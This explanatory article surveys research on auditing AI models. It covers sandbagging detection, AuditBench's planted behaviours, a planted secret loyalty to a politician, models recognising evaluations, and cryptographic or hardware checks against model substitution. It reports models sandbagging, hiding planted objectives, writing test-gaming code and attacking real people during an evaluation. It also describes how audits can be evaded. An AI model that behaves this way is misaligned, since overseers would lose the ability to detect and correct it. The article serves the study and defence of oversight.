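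The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal values. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. If they had judged all five honest, they would have been right about three. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they judged two correctly.

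Taylor and colleagues attribute the first result mainly to reading transcripts and trying prompts, because the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a rise in scores didn't prove sandbagging. In an easier trial game with five other models, black-box methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. One team and ten models are too few to estimate error rates.

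### AuditBench

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that can repeat an audit any number of times. They made 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by training each of 14 behaviours into it in four different ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving purely positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

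Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, that the model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most audits it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

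Three of the extra tools need only queries. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text that has no chat format. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results.

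| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box), which changes internal values to push the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

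The other white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into interpretable features, and activation oracles, models that describe those values in words. None did as well overall as the three scaffolded tools. The five white-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

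Even the best tool's success depended heavily on how the model was trained. That tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Success on these models averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group of models is most like a future model with a real hidden objective, so they advise against relying on results from only one group.

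One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoders, where features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each led to 15 successes. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. But when that model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

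Tools sometimes also produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. Sparse autoencoders found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without scaffolding, the agent never tried it.

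These success rates can't be compared with the detection rates in the earlier change tests. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in an unaltered model. The agent also succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for the other nine. A real auditor who reported ten possible hidden behaviours for every model would not be very useful, even if one of the ten was right 58% of the time.

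### Why the theorems still hold

AuditBench compares particular tools used by one agent, so it doesn't show that query access is more informative than access to the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model and send it any query, so the best possible white-box test is at least as good as the best black-box one. The winning tools had a second model to write their prompts, whereas the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles read the internal values produced by only 50 general prompts. If none of these prompts led the model towards its planted behaviour, its internal values might have contained little trace of it.

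"Black-box" access in these experiments also includes more than an ordinary chat service allows. User sampling and text completion require control over the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so neither tool works in its original form on a service that adds these markers itself.

The black-box tools' successes are also compatible with the undetectability theorems, because AuditBench's behaviours don't depend on a secret key. They appear in everyday conversation or in situations an auditor can think of, such as a discussion of AI laws. If a behaviour shows up in one in 20 varied prompts, there is only a 0.6% chance that 100 independent prompts will all miss it. If the behaviour required a valid digital signature in the prompt, a second model writing varied prompts would have no realistic chance of producing one.

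The failures don't prove that anything is undetectable either. When an agent misses a behaviour in most audits, this shows only that its own methods are weak against that model, whereas the theorems cover every efficient method.

### A secret loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger studied a behaviour with a narrower trigger. They altered versions of Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 model with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each altered model encourages extreme and harmful acts if the user already holds extreme views and the acts would benefit a particular politician. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

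In 200 test conversations that met both conditions, the behaviour appeared 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time for the three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with moderate supporters of the same politician, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger used an AI judge to count these cases and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. They found five errors, all false positives, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

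They then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. Five static techniques used prompts written in advance. The techniques included direct questions about the loyalty, prefilling, and letting the model write the user's messages. The auditors sent each technique's ten prompts three times, giving 30 answers per technique for each model and level. Petri also held 20 conversations with each model at each level.

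| Level | What the auditor knows | Detected by static techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from unaltered models |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | No clear difference |
| 3 | The condition that sets off this loyalty, but not who benefits | 0% | No clear difference |
| 4 | Who benefits, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model | No clear difference |
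| 5 | Both | A check of what the auditor already knows | Behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

The highest detection rate at level 4 was 17% (5 of 30 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 34%), which came from asking the 7-billion-weight model direct questions. The samples are too small to show which technique or model size gives the best chance of detection. Even finding no detections in 30 answers is weak evidence, since that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. But none of the 1,350 answers at levels 1 to 3, across all three model sizes, contained a detection, so techniques of this kind seldom work at those levels.

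An answer counted as a detection only if the model named all three of the politician, the condition and the harmful behaviour. This strict standard makes the zeros at the lower levels less surprising, but it was used because models often invent secret objectives when asked leading questions. Even with strict instructions, the AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models in the study, of which hand review confirmed only 71.

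The static techniques produced no confirmed detections on unaltered Qwen models at any level. But with Petri at level 5, the unaltered 1.5-billion-weight model gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations, compared with 8 for the altered one. Petri was playing angry supporters of the politician, and a small model may go along with such a user even if no loyalty has been planted. An auditor who had tested only the altered model could easily have taken those 8 conversations as proof of planted loyalty.

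The failure at level 3 is notable because the behaviour appears in about 70% of conversations that meet both conditions. If the conversations were independent, an auditor who held three of them would have about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who knows the right kind of user can still miss the behaviour by discussing the wrong politician. Most of the static prompts also asked the model about its loyalty instead of acting out the situation that triggers the behaviour.

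An auditor with a list of suspects could test each politician with each possible condition. Lamerton and Roger tested this approach by swapping other politicians into the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-weight model. The static techniques detected loyalty to the real beneficiary 18% of the time, and to four others 4% to 8% of the time. With 100 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the search would take 100,000 conversations. They consider an exhaustive search impractical even for fairly short lists. It would also fail if the right pair was missing from the list.

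### Noticing the change without finding its purpose

An auditor with the original Qwen model could have noticed much sooner that something had changed. Lamerton and Roger measured how much each altered model's next-token probabilities differed from the original's in ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. For the largest model, the average KL divergence was 0.0040 nats per token.

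They don't work out what this means for a change test, but a simple calculation gives an idea. Imagine an ideal tester who knows both models' probabilities for every token. The tester reads text from one of the models and keeps a running total of the evidence until it favours one model by 20 to 1. A ratio of 20 to 1 is $\ln 20\approx 3.00$ nats, so the average number of tokens needed is about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.0040}\approx 750.$$

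This is about a page and a half of ordinary text, none of which has to mention politics. The same calculation gives about 700 tokens for the 7-billion-weight model and about 1,600 for the smallest model.

The calculation idealises the auditor's position in several ways:

- The tester knows the altered model's probabilities as well as the original's. A real auditor usually has only the original and has to estimate the rest from the service's answers, which takes more data.
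- The service uses exactly the same arithmetic and system prompt as the reference. In practice, rounding and serving software add differences of their own.
- The figure of 0.0040 is an average over recorded WildChat conversations, and other prompts could give more or less evidence.
- The published divergence measures the evidence when the original model is answering. If the altered one is answering, the divergence in the other direction applies. The two are nearly equal when the models' probabilities are close.

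The 750 tokens are also an average, and individual tests vary widely. If the differences are small and spread over many tokens, the evidence after exactly 750 tokens has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so it would point to the wrong model about 11% of the time. A test of fixed length would need about 1,350 tokens to keep the rates of false alarms and missed changes at 5% each.

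Even allowing generously for these problems, a change test depends far less on luck than the audits did. But its result would show only that the model was no longer the original, so the auditor would have learned nothing new if the provider had already announced a fine-tuned version of Qwen.

Three other models in the study show that a larger change is not always easier to understand. Lamerton and Roger trained them on the same behaviour mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary conversation. The models diverged from the original by 0.021 to 0.024 nats per token, so the ideal tester would need only about 125 to 145 tokens to detect the change. But at level 4, the static techniques detected the loyalty in at most 1 of 30 answers.

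### Models that recognise tests

All these audits assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with an ordinary user. This assumption is becoming harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a decline in how well monitors can catch misbehaviour. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

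A model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure of it, or without acting differently because of it. Anthropic's automated audits of the model give some evidence on whether it acts differently. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal values connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that draws attention to this figure, criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. The figure doesn't show whether the model acts better or worse in a test, or by how much.

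If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the absence of any sign of testing triggers its misbehaviour. This trigger can be common in real use and rare in an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations but never in those it identifies as tests, and it identifies 96% of the auditor's conversations as tests. The auditor then sees misbehaviour in 0.2% of conversations, and needs 1,497 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 59 if the model never identified a test. This is a pessimistic use of the 96% figure, but it shows how much test recognition could weaken the evidence from an audit that finds no misbehaviour. Test recognition is less of a problem for change tests, since they look for any difference from a reference and don't need the model to behave naturally.

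Bad behaviour during a test isn't harmless just because the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

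## When the provider chooses which model answers

All the tests described so far examine the model that answers the auditor. They don't show that the same model answers everyone else, because the provider can send different people's requests to different models. This is a separate problem from a model recognising a test and changing its own behaviour.

Some providers serve models other than the ones they advertise. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The usual motive is to save on computing costs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. The 17 services in that audit appear in 187 research papers, according to *AEX* (2026). Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a test of the model's identity and 3 more gave answers far from the official model's. The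 audit could catch these endpoints because they gave the substitute's answers to the auditors as well as to other users.

### Why answers alone can't settle the question

A provider that can tell audit queries from ordinary ones can answer the auditor from the reference model and everyone else from a changed one. The auditor's record then has the same distribution as it would with an honest provider, so the total variation distance is zero, and the false alarm and missed change rates of any test add up to 1. Longer audits and richer outputs don't help. If the provider fails to recognize one audit query in 100, only that query provides evidence, and the auditor needs at least 100 times as many queries as if the changed model answered them all.

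Sensitive inputs and border inputs are efficient because their answers are unusually sensitive to changed weights. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) proves that this sensitivity also makes test inputs statistically distinguishable from ordinary inputs.

Even a provider that can't recognise audit queries in advance can switch models after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The provider tells the auditor what class of model it uses, and the auditor then queries the current model. Afterwards the provider may switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to the audited inputs, since the auditor could send those again. The audit is manipulation-proof if no such switch can change the audited property by more than a small amount.

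Their example of a property is the difference between two groups' approval rates. If the class contains every possible function, the range of values that this difference could still take after the audit is

$$2-s_1-s_0,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of each group that the auditor has queried. Suppose each group has 500 people, and the auditor queries 50 from each and finds that the model approves 25 in both. The provider could then switch to a model that approves all 450 unaudited people in the first group and none in the second. The approval rates would be 95% and 5%, a difference of 0.9. The opposite switch gives −0.9, so the range is 1.8, which matches the formula.

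The formula depends only on how many people the auditor has queried in each group, so no strategy, even one that adapts to earlier answers, can beat random sampling. Less flexible models are easier to audit. If the provider's model must be a single threshold between 0 and 10, ten queries that repeatedly halve the range narrow the threshold to an interval less than 0.01 wide. A later model that agrees with those answers can differ from the original only inside that interval.

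Real models fall between these extremes. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any answers on a limited audit set and still follow a chosen pattern almost everywhere else. For these models they prove only a lower bound on the range, which doesn't by itself show that random sampling is the best strategy. Their experiments still support the general trend. When they audited 10% of the data, flexible tree-based models left a range close to the maximum on two of three datasets, while simple linear models left a very small range on the larger datasets.

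The theorem concerns yes-or-no classifiers, but language models are also very flexible. In the earlier example, an audit record of 200,000 numbers left almost every direction of change unconstrained in a model with 8 billion weights. A random audit still gives a good estimate for the model that answered it. To apply that estimate to the model other users get, the auditor needs queries that the provider can't distinguish from theirs, or evidence other than the answers.

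### Hiding which queries count

Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms with which Japanese regulators looked for scam advertisements, repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the advertisements they found. The regulators' searches then made the site look cleaner than it was. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite this case to motivate a protocol that hides the auditor's real questions in a larger set:

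1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large list of candidate inputs.
2. The provider records an answer to every candidate and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset and reads only those answers, using private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the property of interest, and checks a few answers against ones already known from another source.

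Private information retrieval lets someone read an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one. To read the second of three answers, the auditor encrypts each number in the list (0, 1, 0) and sends the encrypted list to the provider. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds up the products without decrypting anything. The total is an encryption of the second answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. Each query takes about 28 milliseconds for a 128 MiB database and 3.6 seconds for an 8 GiB one.

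In an ordinary audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide an excess difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. It has to change more answers when the subset is hidden from it. Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a provider would have to falsify to hide half of the difference between racial groups in a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. The number was 39 of 1,389 in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 under the protocol. With 50 known answers to check against, the protocol raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, it raises the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

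These rates come from a formula, not from observed cheating. The share of falsified answers doubles because a provider that can't see the subset leaves a safety margin. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability. A smaller number might also succeed, so the higher rates apply to a cautious provider.

The protocol also doesn't hide the audit from the provider, so a provider could fill in the whole list from the reference model. The auditor can guard against this by getting some of the known answers from the public service, as an ordinary customer. But this works only if the provider doesn't recognise those earlier queries.

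### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic commitment binds the provider to specific weights without revealing them. The provider computes a short code, called a hash, from the weights and a random string, then publishes the hash. Finding different weights with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so the provider can't later pass off another model as the committed one. For open models, the random string is unnecessary, and anyone can recompute the hash from the published weights.

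A published hash of a model's weights distinguishes even models that no query can tell apart. For example, the one-neuron networks $3\max(0,2x-1)$ and $0.75\max(0,8x-4)$ compute the same function, but their weights have different hashes. However, the hash doesn't show which weights answered a particular request, because a provider could publish the hash of one model and serve another. Signed receipts, which *AEX* adds to existing interfaces, prove who returned an answer, but users must still trust the provider about which weights produced it.

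A provider can also commit to the calculation behind each answer. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a summary of the model's internal values before learning which answers the auditor will check. The commitment adds 224 bytes per request and at most 2.1% to the running time. A dishonest provider could run the advertised model just to produce the summary, but that costs about as much as serving it honestly. This removes the financial motive for substitution, but doesn't deter someone who wants users to receive altered answers and will pay to run both models.

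### Trusted hardware

Some recent processors can show which weights they loaded. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe a service that runs inside one:

1. At start-up, the processor hashes the software it loads, and that software checks the rest of the system on the disk.
2. The serving program hashes the weights and checks that a model's name always goes with the same hash.
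3. The chip signs a report on the loaded software. The signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer controls, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.
4. The program creates its own encryption key inside the protected area, so that users can check that their connection ends there and not at some other machine.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and includes the hash in every later report, so it doesn't have to reread billions of weights for each answer.

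The protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 GPU with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the delay before the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%.

The weights can stay private, but outsiders need to inspect the serving program, since they can learn little from a hash of unknown software. They also have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the hardware's resistance to physical attacks and leaks. Not every AI processor has this feature. The report covers only connections that someone has checked, so an auditor who verifies their own connection hasn't shown that another customer's request went to the same program.

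### Proofs of correct computation

A cryptographic proof can show that the committed weights produced an answer without requiring the verifier to trust a chip maker. Checking a proof can take much less computation than repeating the work. For example, to check a claimed matrix product $C=AB$, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. A wrong $C$ almost always fails this check, which avoids multiplying $A$ by $B$. Proof systems for language models combine related checks with a commitment to the weights, so the verifier doesn't need the weights themselves.

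*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that produces a proof covering a whole reply, including the random choice of tokens. For 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The verifier needs 19 seconds on one processor core.

The proof covers an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the batch and hardware. The integer version's most likely token matches the BF16 model's at 86.3% of positions, so the provider has to serve the integer version for the proof to apply. Each of Sable's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to leak a closed model. Solberg describes a concurrent system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that hides the weights and works on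 a model with 400 billion parameters. Each FlashProve proof checks a single token by default.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for proofs by requiring them for only a random sample of requests. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision model and returns a commitment to its logits with every answer. The auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer and identifies itself only after receiving the answer. The provider must then prove how far the committed logits are from those of the full-precision model, given the same sequence of tokens. Rounding causes small distances, while quantized or smaller models cause large ones more often. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the total variation distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the provider honestly used BF16 weights, 1.7% with 8-bit weights and 11% with an 8-billion-weight substitute.

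Auditing a single answer from an 8-bit model detects the cheating 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. For an answer from a smaller substitute model, the detection rate is 42% to 99%. If the provider cheats on a tenth of requests, an auditor needs about 2,300 audits for a 95% chance of catching it at least once in the hardest 8-bit case, and 70 in the hardest substitution case.

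Guo and colleagues propose running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a provider after four detections in a day. Assuming a cautious detection rate of 0.1% per audit, this test catches a dishonest provider on at least 30% of days, so the provider's chance of surviving a month is below about 1 in 44,000. The test also assumes that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers are flagged as dishonest. Guo and colleagues saw no such errors in thousands of requests and extrapolated the rate from a statistical model. By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without an error would support only an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate. At that rate, an honest provider would be rejected as often as the dishonest one.

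Recording the logits slows the service by 1% or less. Computing a proof for an audited answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but few requests need a proof. Guo and colleagues present the method as an alternative to trusted hardware, but the prototype's proofs ran inside a protected area on an Intel processor, so an auditor using the prototype would have to trust Intel. Purely cryptographic proofs would remove the need for that trust but would take more computation.

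Sampling can also take place within one answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes random checks on parts of the calculation, without requiring an integer version of the model. If at least half the calculation is wrong, 105 checks all miss it with probability at most $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts at a lucky proof would then succeed with probability below $2^{-40}$. But this guarantee does not cover a provider that skips slightly less than half the calculation in every answer. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of checks, across all three kinds, from 315 to 2,073. The prototype used fewer checks and took 450 seconds of GPU time to make a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

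### Re-running answers on the reference weights

An auditor who has the weights doesn't need a cryptographic proof. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the reference model would have chosen the same tokens as the provider's model. Sampling above temperature zero is random, so even the same model could choose different tokens. To prevent this, the provider and the auditor share the random seed. Many services sample by adding a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $\tau$, to each logit $z_i$ and choosing the token with the highest total. Once the seed fixes the $g_i$, only the logits can change the choice.

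The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the reference model in one pass and gives each token $t$ the score

$$\max_i\,(z_i+\tau g_i)-(z_t+\tau g_t).$$

The score is zero if the reference model would have chosen $t$. Suppose $\tau=1$, the reference logits are (2, 1, 0) and the random numbers are (0.2, 1.15, 0.3). The totals are 2.2, 2.15 and 0.3, so the reference model chooses the first token. A quantized model with logits (1.95, 1.02, 0) has totals of 2.15, 2.17 and 0.3, so it chooses the second token. That token's score is 0.05, the difference between the top two reference totals. Rounding could cause a score that small, so the auditor averages the scores over many tokens.

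An honest provider's tokens match the auditor's more than 98% of the time. The average score distinguishes 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing intermediate values in 8 bits, typically take 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider sends compressed internal values. This version detects 4-bit weights from two tokens but doesn't check the sampling.

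The token version adds no work for the provider, and the auditor's pass is usually several times faster than generating the text. Different hardware makes the token version less sensitive. When the auditor pooled honest results from several set-ups, they couldn't reliably tell from the average score that one Qwen model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

Re-running also lets an auditor check answers that real users received, if the users share them along with the seeds. This avoids the problem of recognisable audit queries, because the provider would have to treat every request as a possible audit. At temperature zero no seed is needed, but a clean result then covers only answers at that setting. The main limit is that the auditor needs the weights, so only the developer or an auditor with privileged access can check a closed model.

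The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | What a successful check shows | Measured cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious audit (Godinot and colleagues, 2026) | The answers come from a list fixed before the provider could learn which ones count | 28 ms per query for a 128 MiB database | That the model behind the list also serves users |
| Commitment alone | The provider has fixed one set of weights | One hash of the weights | The hash function; nothing links the weights to answers |
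| Trusted hardware (Cai and colleagues) | The program at the other end of this connection loaded weights with this hash | 3% to 15% of throughput | The chip maker and the inspected software |
| Full proof (Solberg) | The committed integer model produced this whole answer | 41 to 50 times the computing time | The cryptography and the verifier's software |
| Sampled proof (Guo and colleagues) | Large-scale substitution is unlikely | At most 1% of throughput, plus slow proofs for a few requests | That audit queries look ordinary; Intel, in the prototype |
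| Re-running (Karvonen and colleagues) | The answers fit the reference weights and the seed | One pass through the model per answer | Their own copy of the weights and the sampling procedure |

### Verified weights can still contain a backdoor

A proof can establish that the committed weights produced a given answer, but that doesn't mean the weights contain no harmful change.

If a provider adds the signature-activated backdoor described earlier and then publishes a commitment to the modified weights, the hash matches, the chip signs its report, and re-running the model gives the same tokens. If the key holder triggers the backdoor, the harmful answer also gets a valid proof, because the committed weights produced it.

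A commitment is more useful if it predates the change. If evaluators examined weights with a certain hash in March, and a proof shows that weights with the same hash produced an answer in June, then the answer came from the weights they examined. Their findings still apply to that model, but it also still has any flaws they missed, such as a backdoor the provider planted before March.

A proof also covers only what its statement includes. Song's design commits to hidden prompts and the sampling rule as well as the weights. If altered instructions caused the Grok incidents of 2025, as xAI said, a proof covering only the weights would have been valid for all of those replies.

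## What an external audit can conclude without the weights

An audit report supports only the exact statement it makes. "The model has not changed" can mean at least five things, and queries can establish only some of them.

| Claim | Do queries suffice? | What else the auditor needs | How to word the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as last month | Often enough to refute it, never to confirm it | A record or copy from last month; to confirm the claim, a commitment made then and proof that today's answers come from the same weights | "Answers to these five prompts showed no detectable difference between 1 and 30 November. A change that affects only other prompts could have escaped the test." |
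| Same behaviour on a stated distribution | Yes, up to a stated error rate | A trusted reference, random prompts from the distribution, and queries the provider can't recognise | "None of 3,000 random prompts got a materially different answer. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of such prompts would." |
| No change above a stated size | Yes, if "size" refers to outputs on stated prompts; no, if it refers to weights | A margin fixed in advance, and enough answers to rule out a larger change | "The refusal rate on these prompts is within 2 percentage points of the reference. If it were not, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of giving this result." |
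| No trigger anywhere | No, unless the auditor can try every input | For some backdoors, even the weights aren't enough | "We searched for these kinds of trigger with these methods and found none. We can't rule out others." |
| These exact weights | No | A hash of the weights, and attestation or a proof that links it to the answers | "The program that answered our queries on 3 December had loaded weights with this hash. This does not show that the weights contain no backdoor." |

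If the first claim fails, the auditor should report that the service's outputs have changed, not that its weights have.

The third claim is easy to get wrong because failing to find a change doesn't show that any change is small. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. An ordinary change test presumes that nothing has changed, so a small sample favours the provider.

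Suppose the reference model refuses 10% of a certain kind of prompt, and the auditor sends 100 such prompts to the service. If the true refusal rate has risen to 14%, a test at the 5% level misses the rise about two times in three. To claim that the rate has moved by less than 2 points, the auditor should assume that it has moved by at least 2 points and look for evidence against that assumption. The auditor needs about 2,400 answers to give an unchanged model a 90% chance of passing this test.

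*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives sample wording for audits at different levels of assurance. The example for the lowest level states how long the evaluation lasted and that the auditors had API access, then reports "no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Readers would learn more if the auditor added how often the same methods find the problem in models known to have it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. A change test that needs few queries could help with this, since a positive result would mean that an earlier, more thorough audit may no longer apply.

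### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. The auditor's choice of queries biases the result, and query-only methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures that ordinary test sets miss. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

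By contrast, an auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study the mechanisms behind those failures, and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant capabilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results, which they call outside-the-box access.

Cen and Alur ask which form of access an auditor can least do without. They compare the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. The same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the trained model gives conclusive evidence of how the system behaves. Query access is the weakest form of access to the trained model, and they consider it the necessary minimum. They list four advantages:

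- It doesn't directly expose the provider's algorithms or data.
- The auditor can test situations that haven't yet arisen, including before release.
- The same test works on different models, even after the developer changes the architecture.
- AI systems suit this kind of test. A company's recruiters would need a lot of time to judge hundreds of trial applications, and could misreport their preferences, while software can answer any number of queries.

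The third advantage is especially useful for detecting changes, because an auditor can keep sending the same prompts after the provider replaces the model. The fourth is overstated. Cen and Alur write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the provider sends the auditor's queries to a different model, or if the model detects the test and responds differently.

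The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They differ mainly on how much more access to ask for. Cen and Alur think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny. For hidden changes, how much access helps depends on the type of change. Queries can reveal ordinary fine-tuning, but a cryptographic backdoor may go undetected even with access to the weights.

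Providers have several reasons to refuse deeper access. Cen and Alur mention trade secrets, users' privacy and cybersecurity, and describe the training procedure as arguably a product's most valuable intellectual property. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that leaked test results could show attackers how to get around safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry knowledge from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time.

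Some companies have argued against deeper access in principle. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report this statement, call it unsubstantiated.

One proposed compromise is "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the provider's servers but can't copy the weights. For example, an auditor could have the server subtract one version's weights from another's and return only the total difference for each layer.

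### When more data can replace access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these resources can substitute for another. They simulated three audits, each using a small neural network, called a probe, trained for the task. They varied the probe's size, the amount of data and the depth of access, which ranged from the model's final answer to its hidden layers.

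In the first audit, the probe used between 4 and 100 of a classifier's answers to estimate its fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest probes, more answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

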